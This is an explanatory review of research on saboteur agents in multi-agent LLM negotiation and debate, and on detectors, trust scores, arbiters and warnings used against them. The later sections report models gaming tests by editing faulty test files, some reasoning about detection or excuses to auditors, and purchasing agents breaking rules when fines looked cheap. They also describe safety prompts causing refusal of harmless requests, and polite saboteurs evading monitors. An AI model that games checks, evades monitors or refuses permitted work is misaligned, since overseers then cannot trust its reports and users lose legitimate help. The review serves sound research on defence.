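Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, compared a saboteur given hostile instructions in its prompt with one trained to prevent agreement. Three honest GPT-4o agents and a fourth agent each started at a random position on a line from 0 to 20, and the honest agents had ten rounds to gather at one point. Their prompts made them stubborn, suggestible or neutral, and the researchers ran 50 games with each of the ten possible combinations. In games without an attacker, the fourth agent was neutral.

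| Fourth agent | Games ending in consensus | Average length (rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 95% | 4.32 |
| Prompted saboteur | 86% | 4.56 |
| Trained saboteur | 83% | 4.91 |

The prompted saboteur cut the success rate by nine percentage points, about five standard errors, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. With training, the rate fell a further three points, but this drop is only slightly larger than its standard error, and the trained saboteur did better than the prompted one in just five of the ten combinations. The evidence that training added delay is somewhat stronger, because the difference of 0.35 rounds is about two standard errors.

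The effect was larger in some groups than the average suggests. When two honest agents were stubborn and one was suggestible, the trained saboteur reduced consensus from 96% to 70%, while the prompted one reduced it only to 92%. But two stubborn agents and a neutral one agreed more often with either saboteur present than without. This may be chance, since each figure comes from 50 games. Overall, both saboteurs did far less damage than those in the Qwen3 games. GPT-4o is a stronger model than Qwen3, and four agents have less to coordinate than nine or more.

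### Debate has a right answer and bargaining doesn't

In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read each other's arguments and revise their answers. The usual danger is that the group agrees on a false answer, not that it fails to agree. Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, found that one persuasive adversary lowered accuracy by 10–40% and increased consensus on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents or rounds of debate did not reliably help.

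Other experiments had similar results. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), which tested debates without an adversary, increasing the number of agents from two to six raised accuracy on a set of maths problems from 53.4% to 56.6%, while extra rounds had little effect. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (2024), which included an adversary, larger groups were also more accurate, but their accuracy fell over the rounds about as much as that of smaller groups.

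Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, had ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds and asked each honest agent privately what it thought. With one adversary in the group, an average of 44.8% of honest agents across six models and three sets of questions ended with the false answer, compared with 0.6% without an adversary. The presence of other honest agents made little difference. On a matched set of questions, 39.3% of honest agents in the group of ten ended up wrong, compared with 45.6% of those who faced the adversary alone, a gap that could be due to chance.

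*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, however, describes language-model agents as more sceptical of erroneous messages than traditional software agents. They may still be an improvement on the programs they replace, even if a persistent liar can mislead them.

Unlike a debate question with a known answer, a negotiation over how two operators should share a base station has no correct outcome. An honest negotiator can still check any offer against its own score sheet, which a debater can't do. A saboteur might mislead a debater about which city a building is in, but would find it harder to convince a negotiator that a package worth 40 points meets a threshold of 55. But a saboteur may be able to block a deal just by refusing it, whereas in a debate it has to persuade the other agents.

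*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested how much harm refusal can do. Five parties negotiated over a series of projects, with up to 15 rounds for each, and a deal needed four votes. One party secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. The other four could always have passed a deal that met each one's threshold, yet agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash reached agreement in 47% of games and those on Grok 4.1 Fast in 41.5%. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini reached about 95%, although roughly 15% of GPT-5.4 Mini's agreements included a party that had accepted less than its threshold.

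The experiment had no version without a saboteur, so these figures don't show how many deals the saboteur prevented. Two of the four honest parties were hard bargainers, instructed to hold out for more, and they turned down 72% of the acceptable offers they received in the Gemini games and 81% in the Grok games. But the saboteur's refusal gave each hard bargainer a veto, because a deal needed four of the five votes and all four honest parties then had to vote yes.

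Some honest agents also misread the rule. One reasoned that a distrusted party would probably refuse, "leading to the deal's failure regardless of my vote". But if only that party refused, the agent's own vote could still have decided whether the deal passed.

### Deadlines, majority rules and removal

A deadline guarantees that the talks end, provided that the rules set what happens if the parties have not agreed by then. In the simulated negotiations of *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026), an authority steps in after the final turn and decides whatever the parties have not resolved. In Lamport's Byzantine generals problem, the generals retreat by default if no order arrives.

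A deadline rewards any party that prefers the fallback to a deal. If the network's owner will impose 50 Mbps when talks fail, an operator that expects to get less by negotiating only has to stall. Deadlines can also cut off honest parties that are slow to agree. In the Gemini games of Sarker and colleagues, successful talks took 12.7 of the 15 rounds on average, so a ten-round limit would have ended many of them too soon. But a tighter limit might also have led the parties to settle faster, since one agent rejected a deal in round 8 because it was "way too early to settle". In the red-or-blue game, most groups that agreed did so within 30 of the 50 rounds, and those still divided by then were usually stuck, so a deadline at round 30 would have prevented few agreements.

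Majority rule prevents a single agent from vetoing a deal, at the expense of whoever is outvoted. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), GPT-4.1 played three representatives with conflicting interests and no saboteur. One of them chose the final offer, and all three voted. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and each left one representative's group worse off than it would have been with no deal. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited everyone.

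Unanimity failed so often partly because the proposers rarely offered the available compromise. In a later experiment with Qwen3-Next-80B, Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan. The number of games that ended in a unanimous agreement benefiting everyone rose from 6 to 31 out of 60. Giving the proposer this information can therefore resolve some deadlocks without overriding the objector.

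Under majority rule, a saboteur can't block a deal alone, but it can still cast the deciding vote for one that harms its chosen victim. Stopping as soon as a majority forms is also risky because agents may continue to change their answers. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) gives an example in which the majority answer to a question changed from 17 to 13.

A group can avoid outvoting honest parties by removing the obstructive agent, or at least taking away its special role. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes systems in which a leader coordinates the group's answer. If the leader fails to win a majority within a set number of rounds, the process restarts with a new leader. This would help against a hostile proposer, the most damaging role in the sports-complex game, but each replacement requires another set of rounds.

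Removal also depends on picking the right agent, whether an operator removes it or the other agents shut it out. In one of Ali's games, the three groups would get 41, 42 and 42 points without a deal. The second representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The proposer instead offered one worth 77, 33 and 71, and the second representative voted no while the other two voted yes. The votes alone would make the second representative look obstructive, but it was the only one that had asked for a plan from which all three would gain.

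## Detecting hostile agents from their messages and their conduct

Penalising or removing an obstructive agent helps only if the system identifies the right one. The evidence can come from what an agent writes or from what it does, such as how it votes and whether it keeps its agreements.

Agoran's arbiter, a language model, compares each message with a library of toxic language, collusion patterns and attempts to grab too much capacity. Chatzistefanidis and colleagues tested it on negotiations among five agents. The non-toxic messages came from neutral agents in one test and from disagreeable agents, which are harder to tell apart from toxic ones, in the other.

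| | Toxic against neutral | Toxic against disagreeable |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic messages flagged | 249 | 230 |
| Toxic messages missed | 21 | 40 |
| Non-toxic messages flagged | 1 | 12 |
| Non-toxic messages cleared | 179 | 168 |
| Precision | 99.6% | 95.0% |
| Recall | 92.2% | 85.2% |
| F1 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are toxic, which for the disagreeable group is 230 ÷ (230 + 12). Recall is the share of toxic messages that the arbiter flags, or 230 ÷ (230 + 40). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and it is low if either is low.

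The paper doesn't state who decided which messages were toxic, although it describes human graders for two of its other experiments. Most likely, each message was labeled according to its speaker's persona. Both tests contain 270 toxic and 180 non-toxic messages, the same three-to-two ratio that three toxic agents and two others would produce if they all spoke equally often. People judging two separate sets of conversations message by message would be very unlikely to arrive at identical totals.

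If messages are labelled by the sender's persona, a courteous message from a toxic agent counts as toxic, and an insult from a disagreeable agent counts as non-toxic. Some of the 40 misses may then be messages that nobody would object to, and the test measures how well the arbiter recognises a persona that the researchers deliberately made extreme. The test included no polite saboteurs, so it doesn't measure how many of them the arbiter would catch.

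### When most messages are honest

In these tests, 60% of the messages were toxic. A working marketplace would presumably have far fewer, and that changes what a flag means.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 messages are toxic and the other 950 come from honest agents that disagree firmly. With the error rates from the disagreeable group, the arbiter would flag 85.2% of the toxic messages, or about 43, and 12 in 180 of the honest ones, or about 63. Only 43 of the 106 flags would be correct, about 40%, so most warnings would go to honest dissenters. The arbiter's error rates are the same as before, but it now judges many more honest messages and so wrongly flags more of them.

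The 40% figure is rough because it depends on just 12 false alarms. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 11%, which would make about 30% to 50% of the flags correct. If all the honest agents wrote like the neutral ones, about 90% of the flags would be correct, although that estimate depends on a single false alarm. In either case, most false alarms involve agents that disagree.

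False flags also add up over a negotiation. If each message from an honest but disagreeable agent has a 6.7% chance of a false flag, an agent that sends ten messages has a 50% chance of receiving at least one. A system that waited for four flags in ten messages before acting would wrongly accuse about 0.3% of the disagreeable agents and still catch practically every toxic one. But this calculation assumes that the errors are independent, and they probably aren't, because an agent whose blunt style triggers one false flag is likely to trigger more.

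### A trust score that mostly checks arithmetic

Agoran also gives each agent's decision a Trust Score before sending it to the others. Fixed rules compute the score, without a language model, so that people can audit it. The formula is

T = 0.15 S + 0.85 C

where S measures how well the decision fits the negotiation and C measures the quality of the written justification. Each is in turn a weighted sum of three parts. Multiplying out the weights gives each part's share of the total:

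| Part | What the rules check | Share of T |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Figures in the justification match the true values | 0.68 |
| Logical consistency | No contradictions; words such as "because"; mention of goals | 0.085 |
| Semantic coherence | Technical vocabulary, varied wording, readable sentences | 0.085 |
| Valid offer | The chosen offer is on the permitted list | 0.05 |
| Fit with intent | The chosen offer is close to the best available trade-offs | 0.05 |
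| Agreement with the mediator | The agent chose the offer that the mediator recommended | 0.05 |

To score factual accuracy, the program extracts each numerical claim and computes its relative error. It averages one minus the error over all claims, then subtracts a penalty for each claim off by more than 15%. The penalty is 0.1 for errors up to 50%, 0.3 for errors up to 100%, and 0.6 for larger errors.

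A saboteur can do well on this score by being accurate and polite. In Agoran's live trial, three services shared a base station and chose among three offers. Offer 1 gave a video service called Media-Flex 60.72 Mbps, while offer 2, which all the agents accepted, gave it 60.02. Suppose Media-Flex's agent had been a saboteur and insisted on offer 1 in every round, quoting both figures correctly and explaining that its customers need the speed. The talks end only when everyone accepts the same offer, so it could have blocked agreement indefinitely. It would have lost 0.05 for defying the mediator and scored about 0.95.

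If an honest agent cites a single figure and mistakenly overstates it by 40%, its factual accuracy is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Its Trust Score then falls by 0.34, nearly seven times as much as it would for refusing to compromise.

Chatzistefanidis and colleagues used the score to compare eight models, but did not use it to compare honest agents with hostile ones. On a scale of 0 to 5, GPT-4.1 scored 4.83. A fine-tuned Llama model with one billion parameters scored 2.05 because it got its facts wrong, even though its decisions received full marks. A small firm with a cheap model could therefore look less trustworthy than a saboteur with a good one.

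The score is still useful against an agent that invents network statistics, because the true values are available from the network. The score can't be used to check claims about a rival's quote, a private acceptance threshold or another agent's bad behaviour.

### Looking for the odd one out

Other detectors compare the agents with each other. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents a conversation as a graph, with agents as nodes and their messages as links. After each round, a program converts the text into lists of numbers that capture its meaning. A neural network then combines each agent's numbers with those of the agents that write to it, and estimates the probability that the agent is compromised. The system cuts a suspect's outgoing links so that its messages no longer reach anyone.

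In one test, a chain of GPT-4o mini agents answered common-sense questions while some of them spread misinformation. After three rounds, the attack succeeded in 45.9% of cases without the defence and 27.5% with it.

G-Safeguard learns from labelled examples of attacks. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains only on normal conversations, and simulates hostile agents by adding random noise to the numbers that represent some agents' messages. In use, it gives the highest anomaly score to the agent whose messages are, on average, least similar to the other agents'.

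Miao and colleagues compared G-Safeguard and BlindGuard by the probability that a randomly chosen attacker gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal agent. Guessing would give 50%. When G-Safeguard was trained on the type of attack it was tested on, it scored 94–100%, while BlindGuard scored 60–94%. But when G-Safeguard was trained on malicious prompts and tested on agents with false memories, it scored 60–64%, lower than BlindGuard's 73–79%.

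These tests made the task easier than it would be in practice. Exactly three agents were compromised in every run, and the system always flagged the three with the highest scores. In a group without attackers, the same rule would flag three innocent agents.

Both methods were tested only on shared tasks, such as answering questions and using software tools, and there is good reason to doubt that the results carry over to negotiation. Honest agents that work on the same question tend to write similar things, so an attacker stands out, but honest negotiators want different things. If two premium operators and one low-cost operator share a base station, the low-cost operator's agent may look anomalous just because it argues for less capacity. With only two parties, BlindGuard's formula can't separate them, because each differs from the other by the same amount and both get the same score.

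### Reading an agent's private reasoning

A hostile agent whose messages look harmless may still be detectable from its activations, the numbers that a language model computes internally as it writes. In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) average the final-layer activations from known normal runs and flag an agent whose activations point in a sufficiently different direction from that average.

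On collaborative tasks, this method reached an F1 of 0.94 when the agents worked in synchronised rounds, compared with 0.72 for graph-based detectors. When the agents acted at irregular times, it reached 0.93, while the graph-based detectors fell to 0.38. Graph-based detectors rely on a regular sequence of rounds, which many real systems don't have.

The system can also push a suspect's activations back towards the normal average instead of cutting the agent off. Groups completed 97% of their tasks with this repair, compared with 83% when the system isolated suspects. Repairing agents this way makes sense for a team working for one owner. In a negotiation, the marketplace operator would be altering how another firm's agent reasons. Firms are unlikely to agree to that, or even to give a marketplace access to their models' activations.

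A monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning needs less technical access. *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026) tested one in a negotiation over a used car. The seller's agent knew about a hidden defect, while the buyer's agent had only public market data. The monitor, a third agent, compared the seller's private reasoning with its messages and alerted the buyer whenever the seller concealed something. Buyers with the monitor walked away more often. But less capable buyers often failed to turn an alert into a fair counter-offer, and some accepted exploitative deals after the warning.

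Such a monitor also has access to information that a seller may legitimately keep private, such as the lowest price it would accept. The monitor would have to report the defect without revealing that price, and the seller would have to trust it to do so.

### Judging an agent by its record

A saboteur can write whatever it likes, but its actions leave a record. The simplest such record is a list of broken agreements. If two operators promise to hold back downloads at the evening peak, the network can compare their traffic with the promise. In the simulated competition on a San Francisco street, such a list would have singled out Claude Opus 5, however friendly its messages were. But it would miss a saboteur that rejects every deal, because an agent can only break an agreement it has made.

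Repeated targeting is another possible sign. In the sports-complex game, one package without compensation for the neighbouring cities is ordinary bargaining. An agent that proposes five such packages in a row, and turns down others that would suit it equally well, looks more like a saboteur with a named victim. But an observer who can't see the agent's score sheet can't tell whether the other packages would suit it equally well. An honest party that would have to pay the compensation might make the same five proposals.

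Sarker and colleagues tested how well the honest agents in their five-party negotiations could identify the saboteur from its conduct. The same parties played 20 games in a row. After each game, every honest agent read the public record of proposals, votes and stated reasons, then updated a trust score between 0 and 1 for each counterpart. The scores started at 0.5 and were the only thing carried over from one game to the next.

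The researchers compared three ways of setting the scores. In the free-form method, the model chose its own criteria. Another method used a rubric with five measures of obstruction. The first is the share of an agent's votes that rejected a deal when one more yes would have passed it. The second is the share of its own proposals that failed by exactly one vote, which may mean the agent designs them to fail narrowly. The other three are rejections that almost no other agent shared, support for the agent's own proposals, and votes that contradict its stated priorities.

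The third method, the beta reputation system, dates from 2002. The model only counts each counterpart's good and bad acts, and a formula converts the counts into a trust score. Without the discount for older evidence, the score is (good + 1) ÷ (good + bad + 2), so six good acts and two bad ones give 0.7.

The table shows how often honest agents trusted the saboteur less than any other party. Guessing would achieve this 25% of the time.

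| Method | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 98% | 75–89% |
| Rubric | 74–77% | 96–97% |
| Beta reputation | 90–95% across both models | 90–95% across both models |

These rates are high, given that the saboteur disguised its obstruction as principled bargaining. The best method depended on the agents' model, and the old formula was the safest choice when that model isn't known in advance. Detection also depended on the saboteur's model. When honest agents on each model faced saboteurs on each model and used free-form scores, they identified a Gemini saboteur in 97–99% of assessments and a Grok saboteur in 89–96%.

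As in Agoran's toxicity test, the errors fell on hard bargainers. When Gemini agents used the rubric, only 27–30% of their votes on proposals from distrusted parties were on the saboteur's proposals. Most of the rest were on proposals from honest hard bargainers, who reject many offers, which the rubric counts as obstruction.

It's also easier to rank a saboteur last than to decide that an agent is a saboteur. Every game had exactly one saboteur. Under the beta reputation system, trust in the saboteur stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to where it started, while trust in honest agents rose to 0.75–0.80. A marketplace that suspended agents with scores below 0.3 would not have suspended anyone. Suspending the lowest-ranked agent instead would punish an honest agent whenever there was no saboteur.

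Knowing who the saboteur was did not by itself produce more deals. When agents received only their trust scores, the agreement rate did not rise significantly in any version. It rose for Grok when the prompt also explained how to use the scores in proposals and votes. In a set of games with one hard bargainer instead of two, Grok's agreement rate went from 45.5% without trust scores to 68.5% with free-form scores and this advice. With the advice but every score fixed at 0.5, the rate was only 49%, so the advice alone does not explain the increase. Gemini benefited much less, even though its free-form scores were the most accurate.

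Honest agents also kept misreading the voting rule. When a hard bargainer joined the saboteur in blocking an acceptable deal, it usually distrusted the saboteur already, but it recognised in only 0.8% of these cases that its own vote was decisive.

### Weighting agents by past contributions

A system can also use an agent's record to decide how much its opinion counts, without ever declaring it guilty. In *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025), a team of agents answers a series of questions, and a coordinator gives more weight to agents with higher credibility. After each question, a judge model rates the team's answer with a reward r between −1 and 1 and estimates each agent's contribution c. The update is

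new credibility = old credibility × (1 + ηcr)

where η sets the speed of learning. With η at 0.1, an agent that starts at 0.5 and supplied half of a completely wrong answer drops to 0.475. A single mistake costs little, but an agent that keeps steering the team wrong gradually loses its influence.

The method can work even when most of the team is hostile. With three adversaries among five agents, it raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 agents on school maths problems from 23% to 43%. It did not always beat simpler methods; a plain majority vote did better on the same problems. It also needs a competent judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with a small Llama model as the judge, the accuracy of their best maths team fell by 54%.

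The system was tested on answering questions and writing code, not on negotiation, where it would lack the main thing it relies on, a reward that both sides accept. A judge can check whether a maths answer is right, but a price of $999 for the travel package is excellent for the seller and poor for the buyer. The system would need to reward something like the total gain or the number of completed deals. Rewarding completed deals would lower the credibility of an honest agent that walks away from a bad deal.

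### What suspicion costs

A system can tell its agents to watch for malicious messages themselves instead of relying on a central detector. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects cooperation in a simulated chemistry lab run by seven agents. An attacker sent one agent a message designed to make the group mix chemicals that would explode, and the agents often passed the instruction on.

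The researchers tested two kinds of defence. Safety instructions in the prompt told agents to be wary of suspicious messages, and "vaccines" gave them false memories of having safely handled a different malicious message. Each had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active version, in which it also tries to stop the message from spreading. In a separate test, agents with the same defences received odd but harmless requests.

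| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless odd requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

These are averages over five OpenAI models, with 180 lab runs for each defence. Safety instructions prevented many explosions but also made agents refuse far more harmless requests. The worst case was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose acceptance rate fell from 91.7% to 16.7% under active instructions. None of its runs with that defence ended in an explosion, so the defence would have looked perfect for this model if only explosions had been counted.

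The lab agents shared a goal, so the experiment doesn't show how many deals such wariness would prevent in a negotiation. But good trades often begin with an unusual proposal, such as giving up bandwidth at noon in return for more at midnight, and an agent that treats anything unfamiliar as a threat may refuse. Berdoz and colleagues saw something similar in their consensus games, where a warning about possible saboteurs was enough to make honest agents agree less often.

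The active vaccine prevented at least as many explosions as the instructions did, and agents still accepted as many harmless requests as they did without any defence. Peigné and colleagues suggest that a worked example of refusing one bad message may leave an agent more willing to cooperate than a general instruction to be suspicious. The passive vaccine did not reduce cooperation either, but it improved safety by only about 7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

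## Warnings from an arbiter during a negotiation

The mildest response to a flagged agent is to warn it that it has been flagged. A warning takes nothing away from the agent, which is an advantage when most flags may be on honest dissenters.

Abdelnabi and colleagues suggested moderators for the sports-complex game and listed deceiving the moderator as an attack worth studying. Maestro's design later gave each agent an "arbitral unit", which reads the written justification that comes with another agent's proposal. If the unit classifies the text as malicious, it can issue a warning or a penalty, and the agent's main model takes the verdict into account when it replies. The unit doesn't read the proposed number, so a demand for 100 Mbps with a courteous explanation would probably pass.

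Chatzistefanidis and colleagues left the arbiter out of Maestro's evaluation but included it in a demonstration. As reception worsened, one operator's agent became toxic and pressed to switch the base station off, while the other side asked for at most 20 Mbps. After a warning, the agents settled on 13 Mbps. About 100 seconds later, service was so poor that the operators' agents unanimously switched the station off, as the warned agent had wanted. This shows how hard it is to decide which agent deserves a warning. Nobody ran the same talks without the warning, so its effect is unknown.

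Agoran turned this unit into a separate "judicial branch" and tested its warnings.

### From message to verdict

Agoran's arbiter checks draft agreements as well as messages against its library of hostile tactics. The result is a toxicity score, which a simple program called the incentive engine turns into a response:

| Conduct | Response |
|---|---|
| Harmless | The message passes unchanged |
| Borderline | A soft warning |
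| Malicious, or based on invented facts | An automatic fine that temporarily reduces the agent's influence |
| Consistently constructive | A credit that increases its later bargaining power |

For example, the low-cost operator's agent might get a warning for saying "only a fool would pay for 60 Mbps." It should get a fine if it invents a network fault to scare the others into accepting 20 Mbps. The system announces each verdict to every participant and keeps a permanent record for auditors.

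Chatzistefanidis and colleagues don't specify what losing influence means. Because Agoran requires unanimity, a fined agent could still block a deal by refusing it. A fine would restrain a saboteur only if the marketplace also let the others settle without that agent.

### What the warning test found

In the test, five agents with personas like those in Maestro negotiated for up to ten rounds. Chatzistefanidis and colleagues measured each agent's deviation, the distance between its proposal and the emerging consensus. Neutral and agreeable agents converged fastest, and disagreeable ones were slightly slower. Toxic agents resisted longer, but those that received warnings moved toward the consensus in the final rounds, when their deviation was about 20% smaller than that of toxic agents in negotiations without an arbiter.

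The researchers also ran 100 negotiations of at most four rounds with various mixes of personas, and warnings again narrowed the spread of deviations. The arbiter works in parallel with the negotiators, so it added at most 0.4 seconds to the median time to convergence. These timings show a slight delay, although the paper concludes that arbitration "accelerates consensus".

All these results concern warnings. The paper reports no tests of fines or credits, although its scheme prescribes a fine for clearly malicious conduct. The project's main public summary is the abstract of a June 2026 thesis by Chatzistefandinis, *Agentic AI for 6G radio access network automation*. It describes the judicial branch but gives no new figures for any of its sanctions.

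The 20% figure is hard to assess. The paper doesn't state how many ten-round negotiations it comes from or how much their results varied, so readers can't calculate a standard error. Its account of the test also omits the wording of the warning and the size of the threatened penalty.

### A smaller deviation can hide a worse deal

Suppose four honest agents propose 50 Mbps, a toxic agent proposes 100, and the consensus is the mean of the five proposals. The consensus is then 60, and the toxic agent's deviation is 40. A 20% reduction brings the deviation down to 32, which can happen in more than one way:

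| | Honest agents propose | Toxic agent proposes | Consensus | Toxic agent's deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 50 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Toxic agent gives way | 50 | 90 | 58 | 32 |
| Honest agents give way | 60 | 100 | 68 | 32 |

If the toxic agent concedes, the outcome improves by only 2 Mbps, because one agent's proposal makes up a fifth of the mean. In a two-party negotiation, the same concession would move the mean from 75 to 70.

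If the honest agents concede instead, the deviation shrinks by the same 20%, but the outcome gets 8 Mbps worse. The more natural explanation is that the toxic agent concedes, since the warning targets it. But the deviation can't confirm this, because the consensus itself moves. The agents' proposals would show which side conceded.

The mean is also a generous assumption, because under Agoran's unanimity rule an agent that insists on 90 when everyone else wants 50 blocks the deal just as effectively as one that insists on 100.

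### When the threat of a penalty deters

A warning usually implies that the agent will be penalized if it carries on. Whether this should deter an agent that cares only about its own payoff depends on four quantities: the agent's gain g from hostile conduct, the penalty F for being flagged, the probability d that the arbiter flags a hostile agent, and the probability f that it flags an honest one.

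On average, hostile conduct is then worth g − dF. Honest conduct is worth −fF, because honest agents sometimes pay the penalty too. Honesty pays if −fF is greater than g − dF, which rearranges to

(d − f)F > g

False positives therefore weaken the threat. An agent that may have to pay anyway has less to lose by misbehaving.

Agoran's error rates give the smallest penalty that would work if each agent sent one message:

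| Honest agents resemble | d | f | d − f | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral persona | 0.922 | 0.006 | 0.917 | 1.09g |
| Disagreeable persona | 0.852 | 0.067 | 0.785 | 1.27g |

In Maestro's two-party games, a toxic agent gained about 28 Mbps over a normal one. The penalty would have to be worth about 36 Mbps to cancel that gain when the honest agents are disagreeable.

In a longer negotiation of ten messages, the arbiter would almost certainly flag a toxic agent at least once. If its errors were independent, it would also flag half of the honest disagreeable agents at least once. If each flagged agent receives a single penalty, d − f falls to about 0.5 and the penalty has to exceed 2g, or 56 Mbps. A smaller penalty for every flagged message works better. At just over 3.6 Mbps per flag, a toxic agent loses more than it gains, while an honest disagreeable agent loses about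 2.4 Mbps on average.

The penalty also has to be credible. If only one flag in ten leads to a penalty, the penalty must be ten times as large to deter equally well. Agoran's test used only warnings, so an agent that knew no fine was coming would have had no financial reason to change its behaviour. An agent that learned from experience should have taken the threat less seriously after each unpunished warning, yet the toxic agents gave way late. This is weak evidence that they weren't calculating the expected penalty, though they may have believed that a fine was getting closer.

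The formula also assumes that the arbiter flags hostile conduct more often than honest disagreement. An agent that drops its insults but keeps demanding 100 Mbps may retain most of its gain, g, while its chance of being flagged, d, falls sharply. Once d equals f, the rate for honest agents, no penalty is large enough to deter it. If the arbiter flags polite saboteurs less often than blunt but honest agents, a larger penalty makes sabotage more attractive.

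### Disapproval without a fine, and fines that backfire

People often respond to disapproval even when it costs them nothing. In 2003, David Masclet and colleagues tested this with a public goods game, in which each member of a group divides money between themselves and a shared fund that benefits everyone. In one version, players could assign each other points that expressed disapproval but had no effect on anyone's earnings. At first, these points raised contributions about as much as monetary punishment did, but over time monetary punishment led to higher contributions.

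A fine can also increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. In a 2000 study, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini looked at Israeli day-care centres where parents sometimes collected their children late. When some centres introduced a small fine, more parents came late, and lateness stayed high after the centres removed it. The usual explanation is that parents began to treat the fine as the price of extra childcare.

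Neither finding necessarily applies to language models. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), adding a punishment stage to a public goods game slightly reduced the agents' contributions. At some model sizes, agents contributed most when the prompt called the penalty a "punishment" rather than a "deduction", a "fee" or "points". The wording of a warning may therefore affect agents separately from the penalty it threatens.

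However, some models treat small fines as prices. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. The company told them to keep costs down, and a regulation required certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so obeying the rule cost an extra $2,400.

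When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models always chose a certified supplier. The researchers then added to the prompt that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4 31B. Five models stayed at 100%. The other drops were smaller, and some could be due to chance because each condition had at most 25 usable runs.

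The deterrence condition explains part of this. An unlikely fine of $2,400 costs less on average than the $2,400 saved by breaking the rule, and Gemini treated it as a price for doing so. When the prompt instead described a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, Gemini's compliance returned to 100%. But the condition can't explain why Gemini also complied every time when the prompt mentioned no fine, since breaking the rule then carried no stated penalty.

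This suggests that an arbiter's warning, such as "stop misrepresenting the other side's offer", could work better alone than with a trivial penalty attached. The comparison is imperfect because the purchasing rule came from the agent's own company, while an arbiter's warning comes from outside and may contradict what the agent's principal wants.

### Does a warned agent calculate or obey?

A simpler explanation than deterrence is that the model treats a warning as an instruction rather than as information about future penalties. A toxic agent is toxic because it was prompted to be, and a warning adds an instruction to do the opposite. The model may then compromise between the two instructions without considering any penalty, which might produce a 20% reduction in deviation.

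The closest comparison between a threat and a rule comes from programming. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave five models 20 small coding tasks, each with a specification and five tests. One test in each task contradicted the specification, so an honest solution couldn't pass all five. An agent counted as cheating if it edited the tests or changed its program to satisfy the faulty one. In half of the 600 runs, the prompt included a warning that a human auditor would review every file change.

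Two Claude models never cheated. The audit notice reduced cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol from 97% to 75% but hardly affected DeepSeek V4 Pro or Qwen3.7-Plus. Across the five models, the reduction was not statistically significant after the planned correction for multiple tests. In a later extension, Kimi K3 cheated in 57 of 60 runs without the notice and 26 of 60 with it. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in every run, with or without the notice.

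Some models that the notice did not deter still considered detection more often when they cheated. The share of cheating runs in which the model's reasoning considered detection rose from 18% to 53% for DeepSeek and from 17% to 62% for Qwen. In one run, Qwen edited the test file and reasoned that a human auditor would understand why. An arbiter's warning could similarly lead an agent to prepare a better excuse.

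A plain rule was far more effective. Ozer and Nti added a sentence telling the agents to give the specification priority, leave the faulty test failing and explain the conflict. None of the seven models cheated in 280 runs with this rule. Five of them had cheated earlier, in 88% of their comparable runs.

The rule had an advantage over the audit notice because it told the agents exactly what to do. The prompt also assured them that reporting the conflict was acceptable, which removed much of the reason to cheat. Nobody had instructed these agents to cheat, so a rule might work less well on agents whose persona prompt demands manipulation. Still, the result shows that models can change their behaviour completely without the threat of a penalty.

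### What a placebo message might do

Agoran compared a warning with no message, so some of the effect may come simply from hearing from an arbiter. A placebo message of similar length, sent at the same moment, could test this without criticising or threatening the agent. It might read, "The arbiter has received your proposal and added it to the record."

Other experiments suggest that even a neutral message can change an agent's decision. Okamoto and colleagues asked purchasing assistants, "can you double-check that?" Many that had broken the rule switched to a certified supplier, while those that had complied usually kept their answer. The question contained no threat or indication of which choice was wrong.

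A message can also have a larger effect because it arrives in the middle of a conversation. Ozer and Nti measured models' discount rates by asking them to choose between smaller sums of money now and larger sums later. A sentence telling the models they were under pressure raised the rate 2.8-fold in a fresh conversation and 12.6-fold when it followed an earlier set of answers. The researchers suggest that models treat a repeated question as a request for a different answer. A toxic agent might likewise treat a message from the arbiter as a cue to change its proposal, regardless of what the message threatens.

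The arbiter's manner may matter too. In *The Social Laboratory* (2025), two agents with contrarian personas struggled to agree under a neutral moderator, but agreed much more often under one with a "Consensus Builder" persona. This comparison changed the moderator's role and imposed no fine for disagreement, so some apparent deterrence may be due to encouragement alone.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

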